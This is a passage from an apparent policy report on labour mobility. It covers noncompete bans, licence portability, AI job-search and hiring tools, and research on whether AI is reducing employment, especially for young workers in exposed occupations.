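Hawaii banned noncompete clauses for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that mobility rose by 11% and pay for new hires rose by 4%, though the pay result covers only people who changed jobs. They also compared states and found that, eight years after starting a job, technology workers in a state with average enforcement had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned nearly 5% less in total than similar workers in a state that did not enforce the clauses. The Hawaiian ban is better evidence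 than this comparison, because workers who choose a state without enforcement, such as California, may already be more ambitious. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz studied changes in state law over time and also found that stricter enforcement lowers pay and mobility, even among workers just across the border in another state.

Employers defend non-compete clauses as a way to protect training and trade secrets. A firm that spends $10,000 teaching someone a skill loses the money if a rival hires them a month later, so without some protection it may not teach them. Consistent with this, Starr found that workers received about 14% more training in states with average enforcement than in states with none. They also earned about 4% less per hour, so the training does not seem to have paid off for them. But Lavetti, Simon and White found that doctors with non-compete clauses had faster pay growth, perhaps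 because their practices were willing to pass patients on to them.

The defence of non-competes is weakest for the workers Oregon's ban covered. A sandwich maker has few secrets to take to a rival, and the training takes days. An employer has a real interest to protect when an engineer knows next year's product, but confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law already cover much of it. These are harder to enforce than a non-compete, since the firm must usually show that the former employee used or disclosed confidential information, or was about to.

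The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, adopted a nationwide ban on noncompete clauses in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and in September 2025 the Commission dropped its appeal and turned to cases against individual employers. The rules therefore depend mainly on the state. California, North Dakota and Oklahoma have long refused to enforce nearly all noncompete clauses, and Minnesota has banned new ones since July 2023. Colorado and Illinois, among others, void them for workers who earn less than a set amount. Florida, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that allows clauses of up to four years for highly paid staff.

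Workers also have to know about a ban on noncompete clauses for it to protect them. Starr, Prescott and Bishara found that employers use the clauses about as often in states that won't enforce them as in states that will, and that workers in the former still turn down job offers because of them. If a worker believes the clause is binding, a letter from the labour department saying otherwise may help more than the law itself.

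### Occupational licences

The share of American workers who need a government licence rose from under 5% in the 1950s to 29% in 2008. Johnson and Kleiner found that people in occupations with a state-specific exam were 36% less likely to move between states than people in other occupations. They found no such gap for occupations with a national exam. When states agreed to recognise each other's lawyers, more lawyers moved.

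Under a compact that began around 2000, a nurse licensed in one member state can work in the others. DePasquale and Stange examined records of 1.8 million nurses and other health workers and found no increase in nurses' mobility or work, even in counties next to another member state. Nurses could already transfer a licence fairly easily, so the compact may have removed only a small obstacle.

In 2019 Arizona began recognising most occupational licences from every other state, and more than 20 states have since passed similar laws. Bae and Timmons found that moves into these states rose by roughly half among people whose licences had been hardest to transfer. Few people move between states in any year, so the number of extra movers was small. Employment in those occupations rose by about one percentage point, mostly among people who already lived in these states.

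These studies provide much less evidence about pay. A hairdresser who can start work on arrival gains the wages she would have lost while requalifying. But established hairdressers then face more competition, so recognition may lower the pay of people who stay, whereas a ban on non-compete clauses seems to raise it. Customers could also lose if some states train people badly, so the laws generally require a clean record and often some experience.

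### How removing a barrier differs from giving cash

When a law removed a clear obstacle, job switching usually rose by between 8% and 18%. If the payments in the German trial had raised the rate of moves as much as Oregon's ban did, the share of time recipients spent with a new employer would have risen by roughly 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The trial's results rule out a rise of more than 2.5 points, so cash probably had a smaller effect on switching in Germany than the ban had in Oregon, even though only one in seven of the Oregon workers had been bound by a clause.

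The comparison may understate the effect of cash, because Germany's public benefits already made changing jobs less risky. An American with no savings might respond more to it.

A ban on non-compete clauses costs taxpayers almost nothing, and employers bear most of the loss, while public insurance costs taxpayers a lot. Public insurance partly resembles a cash payment, since it gives people something they would otherwise have to buy. But cash is a poor substitute for it, because $1,000 a month comes to $12,000 a year, and the average employer policy for a family cost nearly $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF.

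Removing a barrier does little for people who have no other job to go to. A warehouse worker in a town with one warehouse gains nothing from the right to join a competitor, and neither a portable licence nor a voided noncompete agreement provides an income to someone whose occupation has disappeared. Cash would help both workers. But Oregon's noncompete ban also pressed employers to raise pay for workers who stayed, which a small cash trial cannot do.

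## Whether AI tools make it easier to find and change jobs

Workers still have to find out who is hiring, even if non-compete clauses are banned and licences are portable. Workers and employers now use AI to find vacancies, write applications and select candidates, and researchers have tested some of these tools in very large experiments.

### Finding vacancies

The largest experiment ran on Platsbanken, a Swedish job board that lists almost all the country's advertised vacancies. For *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) built a system that recommended jobs based on users' clicks. If two users had viewed many of the same advertisements, it suggested to each jobs that the other had viewed. The researchers randomly chose which of 1.9 million users saw suggestions and which of 605,000 vacancies could be suggested.

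Users who saw suggested workplaces had a 0.65% higher employment rate over the next six months. If 600 of every 1,000 users would have had a job anyway, that means about four more with jobs. The gain is small, but showing someone a list costs almost nothing. A suggestion raised a user's chance of working at the suggested workplace by 2% overall. The extra applications alone would have raised it by 3.1%, but many were for jobs that were harder to get. Competition from other users who saw the same suggestion made almost no difference.

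For *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (2024), Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues emailed about 500,000 job seekers in France the names of firms that were likely to hire, and compared these job seekers with 300,000 others. They spread the recommendations over 40,000 workplaces so that none would get too many applications. The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. Few people acted on the emails, which raised the share applying to a recommended firm by only about one percentage point, to 7%.

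A job recommender should also consider both how much a job is worth to someone and their chance of getting it. Suppose one job is worth 100 to someone who has a 1% chance of getting it, and another is worth 60 with a 5% chance. Applying for the first is worth 1 on average and the second 3, yet a system that predicts clicks may rank the first higher. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) compares ways of weighing these two factors in experiments with 18,947 and 30,973 French job seekers. Everyone received recommendations, so the experiments can rank the algorithms but can't measure how many people found work because of the recommendations.

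### When many people get the same advice

A Danish experiment at first found much larger gains, but then found that they disappeared. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, ran the experiment through the website that Danes on unemployment benefit must visit every week. Of about 92,000 people, some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, some saw suggestions of other occupations, and some saw both. The researchers also gave advice to a larger share of job seekers in some regions than in others.

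Where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, either kind raised recipients' earnings and working hours by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters received it, recipients did no better than the control group. People with similar backgrounds had received similar advice and were competing for the same vacancies. Those without advice did slightly better, if anything, because some of their rivals had gone elsewhere. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a later version of the study, still finds that gains shrink as more people receive advice.

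The Swedish system probably avoided congestion because its lists were more personal, while the Danish one offered everybody in an occupation the same few alternatives. The Swedish suggestions also changed behaviour much less, so they were less able to cause congestion. A tool that worked as well as the Danish advice and reached everyone might cause the same congestion the Danish system did.

### Changing occupation

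Advice causes less crowding if it sends people where employers are short of staff. In spring 2021, the Dutch employment service wrote to 20,125 people who were looking for work in occupations with few vacancies. It told them how poor their prospects were and suggested occupations with better prospects that people like them had often moved into. *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (Belot, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) compared them with about 10,000 who got no message. Among people with no paid work whose occupations had lasting problems, the message raised employment by 5.2% and earnings by 6.4% after 18 months.

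Some of those jobs would have gone to somebody else. In Belot and colleagues' model, one job is lost for every three gained, which leaves a large net benefit from just sending a message. But this estimate depends on the model because the experiment, unlike the Danish one, did not vary the share of people advised by region.

The Dutch service drew its suggestions from millions of old résumés, without machine learning. Belot and colleagues argue that systems trained on people's searches tend to show them more of what they already look for, which doesn't help a travel agent who needs to find work in another industry. Other approaches also look promising. In *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) assessed the skills of more than 1,250 job seekers and found that suggestions based on those skills were particularly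 effective for people with little experience or a previous job that suited them poorly. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026), automatic suggestions helped long-term unemployed people find stable jobs.

Employers still prefer people who have done the work before. In the French experiment, applications within a person's own occupation succeeded 1.5 times as often as applications to neighbouring occupations.

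AI might narrow that gap by reducing the skill a new job requires. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites studies in which AI helped customer-support staff solve problems faster and programmers write code faster. If AI lets newcomers quickly do work that used to take a year to learn, switching jobs becomes easier. But faster work with AI doesn't show that employers will hire outsiders. Jobs that anyone can learn quickly also attract more applicants, which may lower pay, and employers may need fewer people to do them.

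### Writing the application

Help with writing makes individual applicants more likely to be hired. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) describes an experiment on nearly 500,000 newcomers to an online labour market. A randomly chosen half got a tool that corrected spelling and grammar and suggested clearer wording, which raised their chance of being hired by 8%. In the 2023 draft of the study, employers rated the work of both groups at 8.8 out of 10, which suggests that the tool did not mislead them into hiring worse workers. The tool probably helped because clear writing lets employers see what an applicant can do.

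That experiment took place in 2021, before ChatGPT. Unlike a spelling checker, a chatbot can write the whole letter, including the parts that suggest the applicant has read the advertisement carefully. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how this affected hiring for coding jobs on the freelance website Freelancer.com. Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and people who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. After ChatGPT's release, employers valued tailored letters much less, and tailoring no longer predicted who would finish.

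Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which cover letters reveal nothing about ability. In it, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes that employers find no substitute for the letter.

Employers relied less on tailored cover letters and more on workers' reputations once AI could write the letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the same website before and after it launched its own letter-writing tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, while the link between a reply and the worker's reputation on the site grew 22% stronger. The paper found no change in total hiring or pay. The shift still matters for people changing direction, because a bookkeeper can use a letter to explain why she would make a good programmer,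 which her work history doesn't show.

### Why more applications don't create more jobs

AI also makes it easy to apply for more jobs. Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete for 20 jobs, and each sends either five or ten applications.

| | Everyone sends 5 | Everyone sends 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 25 | 50 |
| Chance that an application succeeds | 4% | 2% |
| Each person's chance of a job | 20% | 20% |

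If one person sends ten applications instead of five and nobody else does, their chance of getting a job nearly doubles from 20%. Once everyone sends ten, each person's chance returns to 20%, and anyone who still sends five has a chance of about 10%. Each applicant therefore has a reason to keep sending ten, although they would all be as well off if everyone went back to five. Employers also have twice as many applications to read. If they have time for only 25 per job, half go unread, and the most suitable person's application may be among them.

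According to Galdin and Silbert, the average job on Freelancer.com received 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Each application's chance of winning fell by 55%, while the share of jobs that employers filled hardly changed. AI was only part of the cause, since 46% more workers applied in the second period and each sent only about a quarter more applications.

Ordinary employers report a similar rise in applications. Recruiters now handle about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios (2026). The software company Workday reported a median of 69 applicants per filled job in October 2026, up from 58 a year earlier, while the time to fill a job stayed at about 60 days, according to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026).

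A weak job market explains part of the rise. LinkedIn's chief executive says that job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). If that is the increase per person, it accounts for only a small part of Ashby's near-tripling, and the rest would mean about 2.2 times as many people competing for each hire. This estimate is rough because the two companies use different starting dates and have different customers, but it suggests that chatbots did not cause the whole increase.

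AI agents could make the job search much worse. eMarketer's *The AI hiring arms race is pitting bots against recruiters* describes two, Sonara and Jobhire, that scan advertisements and apply to hundreds of jobs on a person's behalf. The head of the recruiting-software company Greenhouse told Fortune (2026) that such a tool costs about $20 and that employers can no longer tell who really wants the job. In a survey reported by Cawley (2026) in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they had mistaken for AI, though the figure doesn't distinguish recruiters who did so once from those who do it daily.

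AI tools can also lead employers to waste applicants' time. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) randomly offered employers AI-written drafts of job advertisements. Those employers were 19% more likely to post a job, but they didn't hire more workers, because many of the extra advertisements came from employers who weren't serious about hiring.

According to MIT Sloan, Wiles has suggested a small charge for posting, which would discourage them. In the example above, a limit of five applications per person would halve the reading without preventing anyone from getting a job. But the limit has to be strict. Freelancer.com gives free members six applications a month but sells an allowance of 100 for $8.95, and its employers were still flooded with applications.

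### Getting through selection

Employers have turned to AI to help with hiring, and applicants benefited in at least one large trial. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

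| | Effect of the AI interview |
|---|---|
| Applicants receiving an offer | 9.73%, against 8.70% with a human |
| Applicants who started the job | 18% more |
| Applicants who started and stayed at least a month | 17% more |
| People who had accepted an offer and were still employed after a month | 6% more likely |

Most of the 17% comes from the extra offers. The 6% is a better sign that the AI interviews led to more suitable matches, although a month is a short time to judge this. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. The AI covered more of the required topics than human interviewers did, which gave recruiters more information.

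The firm made an offer to every applicant who met its standard, so one applicant's success did not directly reduce another's chance of getting an offer. An employer with a single vacancy can use a better interview to choose a better person, but will still hire only one person.

Interviews could also replace some of the information that letters have lost. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), 21% of applicants who completed an AI interview had listed a required technical skill on their résumé but showed no knowledge of it.

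The evidence on bias is mixed. In the Philippine trial, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people. Software that rejects applicants before any interview is a separate risk. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) uses a simulation to show how keyword filters discard qualified people who describe their experience without the expected keywords. Matching by meaning recovered many of them but also let through more unsuitable applicants.

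Screening software shared by many employers harms applicants more than bad software at a single firm. If five employers each have an 80% chance of rejecting an applicant and decide independently, the chance that all five reject them is 33%. If all five use the same software and it always gives the same answer, that chance is 80%, and an applicant rejected by one gains nothing by applying to the other four.

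In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, an experiment with 4,562 job seekers, about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would do the matching. But 78% of the Philippine applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, so people may object less to AI itself than to the competition they expect it to bring.

### People who already have a job

Most of the experiments on job-search advice followed unemployed people. The Swedish experiment also included people with jobs, but suggestions were about twice as effective at getting unemployed users into the recommended workplaces as they were for the others. The freelance studies cover one-off tasks that take hours or days, so winning one isn't a change of employer in the usual sense.

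In theory, workers with jobs could gain a good deal from AI tools, because they search in their spare time. In the earlier example, the worker who received $1,000 a month in cash would not look for a $300 raise, because it added 0.072 to utility and the effort of searching subtracted 0.08. An AI tool that halved the effort would reduce that loss to 0.04 and make the search worthwhile. But if everyone else used the tool too and the worker's chance of getting the job fell by half, the expected gain would drop to 0.036, and the worker would again not search.

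AI tools also do little to ease the last step, the decision to leave. Even a worker who finds a suitable vacancy gives up seniority by moving, and may be unable to pay the rent if the new job falls through. Applications per hire have nearly tripled since early 2021, yet Americans quit their jobs less often than they did just before the pandemic. Weak hiring may be masking some benefit from the tools.

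## What employment records show about AI and job loss so far

Weak hiring in the United States could have an ordinary cause, such as caution among employers, or employers could already be using AI for work they would once have hired people to do. The automation argument for a guaranteed income holds only if the second explanation is at least partly right and jobs disappear faster than people can move into others.

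Researchers usually test whether AI is causing job losses by comparing occupations with different levels of exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not always put a job at risk. An accountant may use AI to serve more clients, while a call centre may use it to answer calls in place of staff.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most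 exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

This 19% gap does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them, because the gap also widens when young people take other jobs instead. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten of the first group worked in other jobs instead, the totals would be 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, with just as many people employed. Such shifts may explain part of the gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, so young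 people still did worse than older workers.

The gap is also small compared with the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups at the start. Even if AI caused the entire gap, its effect would amount to at most about 1.2% of the sample's jobs.

The best evidence that AI is involved in job losses comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its AI system, Claude, by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more in occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common. The difference was under 2% for workers over 30. Jobs in which people mostly work alongside AI showed no such decline. A general slowdown would not obviously produce this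 pattern, but offshoring might, because jobs that are easy to hand to a machine may also be easy to send abroad.

Pay has hardly responded to AI. Base salaries changed similarly in jobs more and less exposed to it, and starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. Employers may be slow to cut pay, or they may have adjusted bonuses and shares instead, which the salary data leave out.

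### Fewer hires, with few extra layoffs

In the ADP records, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. The gap in young people's employment between these occupations opened because employers hired fewer of them into exposed jobs.

National unemployment data fit this account. In a Cleveland Fed commentary, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing or leaving jobs at a faster rate. This weakens Bourne's objection that unemployment had not risen where exposure was highest.

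Slower hiring can raise unemployment without a single extra layoff. If a share *s* of workers become unemployed each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate settles at

*s* / (*s* + *f*)

With *s* at 1% and *f* at 25%, the rate is 3.8% and the average search lasts four months. If *f* drops to 20%, the rate rises to 4.8% and the average search lengthens to five months.

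Unemployment insurance claims in California also provide some evidence of layoffs. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) track these claims in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the tracker's findings as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Claims are good for detecting layoffs, but they miss graduates who have not been hired.

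A general hiring slump could also produce part of the gap among young workers. Each year about a quarter of the people aged 22 to 25 turn 26 and leave the group. An office that recruits graduates has to replace nearly all of them with new hires, while a warehouse already employs many 21-year-olds who will soon turn 22. Suppose each starts with 100 workers in the group, and half of the warehouse's replacements come from its own younger staff. If both cut hiring by a fifth, the office loses five people from the group in a year and the warehouse only two or three. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

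Nationally, the share of employees quitting each month has fallen from about 3% in late 2021 to 2.1%, while layoffs remain near 1%. A firm can shrink by 10% without layoffs if it stops replacing people who quit, which takes about three and a half months at the late-2021 rate and about five at the present rate. If quits stay low and firms want to automate quickly, more of the job cuts may have to come through layoffs.

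### What Danish registers add

Exposure measures show what AI could do in a job, but not whether an employer uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured actual use in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* by surveying workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces replied, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of pay and hours.

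One study compared how pay and hours changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average differences were close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2%. This held even for daily users and for people who said that chatbots made them much more productive. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new work, such as checking what the AI produced.

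Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms stopped hiring juniors because they adopted AI.

The Danish evidence does not settle whether AI has caused job losses in the United States. The records end in December 2024, and AI systems can now carry out long tasks that chatbots could not do then. Comparing workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not would also miss any effect that was the same in both. For example, if every law firm postponed hiring trainees because it expected AI to do their work soon, the comparison would show no difference.

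Danish chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. By the end of 2024, this amounted to about four extra full-time workers in a new occupation for every 100 users. Those who moved tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Averaged across all users, the extra moves would add only about half a percentage point to earnings growth (4% of 12 points), too little to show up clearly. People who take up chatbots early may be more ambitious anyway, so the tools may not have caused all these moves. Still, the moves are some evidence that AI can open an occupation to newcomers as well as close one.

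### Graduates and the wider workforce in 2026

Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried this year that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but did not qualify as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

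*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Both findings can be true. If one graduate in five held such a degree and the others were unaffected, a 5-point fall in that group's employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by one point, which a household survey could easily miss. Graduates who take worse jobs or return to university also do not count as unemployed.

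Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole workforce. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, written by members of the team, reports that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their main measure is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. It would detect a large shift from programming to nursing, but it would not detect AI removing a tenth of the jobs in every occupation, because the mix would stay the same. It also gives little information about which workers within an occupation are missing out.

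In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to improve the measure of exposure by combining what language models could do in theory with what people use Claude for, giving more weight to tasks that users hand over completely. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was only just statistically significant. Kaymak's later finding on unemployment is less reassuring, perhaps because the data are newer or the two studies group occupations differently.

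Job advertisements give faster but less reliable signals. In September 2026, Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at −29%, compared with −40% in July. Because this gap can shrink by about a quarter in two months, it is a poor guide to lasting job loss. AI has also made advertisements easier to write, so a posting is now weaker evidence that an employer intends to hire.

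### Why careful studies disagree

Studies disagree much less when they are compared by workers' age. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) research note contrasts two of them. Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI up to 2024, while Tucker found less early-career hiring in exposed industries. These results are compatible because a sector can add experienced staff while hiring fewer beginners.

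The estimated fall in employment depends more on what researchers hold constant than on how they measure exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative measures, and each showed employment of 22- to 25-year-olds falling by 10% to 13% in the most exposed group. The table shows how much more employment of this age group fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with different factors held constant. These figures use firms with records going back to 2018.

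| Held constant | Difference in employment growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the results. Higher rates were a possible explanation for the job losses because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The occupations most sensitive to rates include construction, which has little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes mostly from industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

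Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, to −9. That is the better figure if the pandemic damaged students' education or the market for graduates weakened for some other reason. But AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If that is why graduates are struggling, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. No occupation in the group least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few comparisons that could show which explanation is right.

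Overhiring after the pandemic explains some of the decline but probably not most of it. Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took employment below its earlier relative level. Removing technology firms or computer occupations from the data makes little difference, so the decline is not just a correction in the technology industry.

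Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent effect of AI is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data and still found that exposure to AI predicted a falling share of young recruits. Both AI and remote work could have an effect, since inexperienced staff may be harder to train remotely, and jobs that people can do from home also tend to be jobs that AI can help with.

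The largest uncertainty is whether ADP's clients represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the national survey shows the exposed group doing better. The evidence of a decline is therefore strongest in private office work and does not support applying the 19% figure to all young Americans. Changes to the survey's population weights account for some of the difference between the sources, and ADP's clients may also have lost work to small new firms outside the sample.

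### What layoff announcements count

Announced layoffs attract more attention than hires that employers never make. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find work, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. In May 2026, employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts, or 40% of the month's total. The figure for October was 1,265. In November it was 20,992, or 28%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

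Over the first 11 months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Total announced cuts, however, fell 41% to 692,510. The official count of layoffs and discharges, which covers far more employers, is about 1.6 million a month. Even if all the AI cuts announced in November took place that month, they would equal 1.3% of that count.

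Many announced job cuts will not happen right away. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, notes that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If a company announces 15,000 cuts over four years, the count of announced cuts includes all of them at once, though the company will shed only about 310 jobs a month. Companies may also name AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, or cut staff to pay for data centres that have not yet replaced anyone.

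The count can also be too low. It leaves out trainee jobs that a bank never advertises and contractors whose agreements end quietly. An employer worried about bad publicity may call an AI layoff "restructuring". Most of the change in the payroll records comes from reduced hiring, which a layoff count would miss even if every employer were honest. The announcements are more useful as a sign of which industries plan to automate. In November, insurers and makers of consumer products joined the technology firms.

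### Changing jobs when few employers hire

In a market with few hires and few layoffs, workers are safe in their current jobs but take a risk by moving. For example, a worker earning $4,000 a month might be offered a job that pays $300 a month more. The worker would have no seniority there, so the chance of a layoff in the next year would be 10%, compared with 2% in the old job. If finding another job takes four months, the extra risk costs $1,280 on average (8% × 4 × $4,000). Subtracting that from the $3,600 in extra pay over the year leaves an average gain of $2,320. If finding another job takes eight months, the risk costs $2,560 and the average gain falls to $1,040.

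A cautious worker without savings might accept the first gamble and refuse the second. Cash could help pay the rent if the move went wrong, but it would not shorten the job search.

Researchers know less about where people go when they leave exposed jobs. In the ADP records, young workers switched between more and less exposed occupations at about the same rate as before, so the shift seems to come mainly from the occupations they start in. The graduates in the Census Bureau data moved to lower-paying sectors, while many of the Danish chatbot users moved to better-paid work. Some of those Danes went into office support and IT support, which do not require formal credentials but are themselves highly exposed, so these routes may not stay open.

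### Who is poorly placed to move

Being exposed to AI is a different problem from being unable to cope with a job loss. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Manning and Aguirre rated 356 occupations by how well their workers could handle a forced job change. They considered workers' savings and age, how easily their skills transfer to other work, and how many jobs exist where they live.

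The quarter of occupations most exposed to AI employs 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Lawyers and programmers, for example, tend to have savings, portable skills and homes near large cities. Another 6.1 million people, about 4% of the workforce, are highly exposed and have little capacity to adapt. Many are secretaries, receptionists and other clerical staff.

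This group's situation supports targeted help more than paying everyone. Cash directly improves only one of the four things Manning and Aguirre measured. It would let a 58-year-old office clerk in a small town go longer without work, but she would still need a nearby employer who wanted her skills. The ratings are also averages for whole occupations, so they don't show which individuals are vulnerable, such as a programmer with large debts. They describe people already working in these occupations, while the job losses so far have mainly affected young people trying to enter them.

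### How far forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree about both the number of jobs that AI will remove and the time it will take.

| Forecaster | Period | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025) | One to five years | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with US unemployment at 10% to 20% |
| Goldman Sachs economists (2025) | About ten years | 6% to 7% of US workers displaced, with a range of 3% to 14% |
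| World Economic Forum survey of employers (2025) | 2025 to 2030 | AI and data processing remove 9 million jobs worldwide and create 11 million |
| Germany's employment agency (2026) | 15 years | About 800,000 German jobs lost and a similar number created |

The German figure works out to about 0.1% of jobs a year. The central Goldman Sachs estimate is about 0.65% a year, or roughly a million American workers. That would add about 5% to the roughly 19 million layoffs and discharges in a normal year. An economy can absorb losses on that scale if new jobs keep appearing, though many individuals would suffer, and displaced workers often earn less for years.

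Amodei's forecast, made in May 2025, is for unemployment to reach between 10% and 20% by 2030. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The forecast rise would put another 6 to 16 of every 100 people in the labour force out of work at the same time. Amodei knows better than most economists what the next AI systems can do, but not necessarily how fast an insurance company will reorganise around them.

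The sceptics' numbers may be out of date as well. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Acemoglu based that estimate on earlier systems, and AI's abilities have since grown much faster than most economists expected. The lower forecasts in the table also depend on the disputed assumption that the new work will still need people.

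### Signs that moving is no longer enough

Job losses in occupations exposed to AI would not by themselves show that displaced workers can't find other work. Suppose AI displaces 500,000 people a year. If 500,000 displaced people find work each year, the number still searching stays constant, however painful each search is. If only 400,000 do, the number grows by 100,000 a year, and training courses will help only if they lead people into jobs that would otherwise stay vacant.

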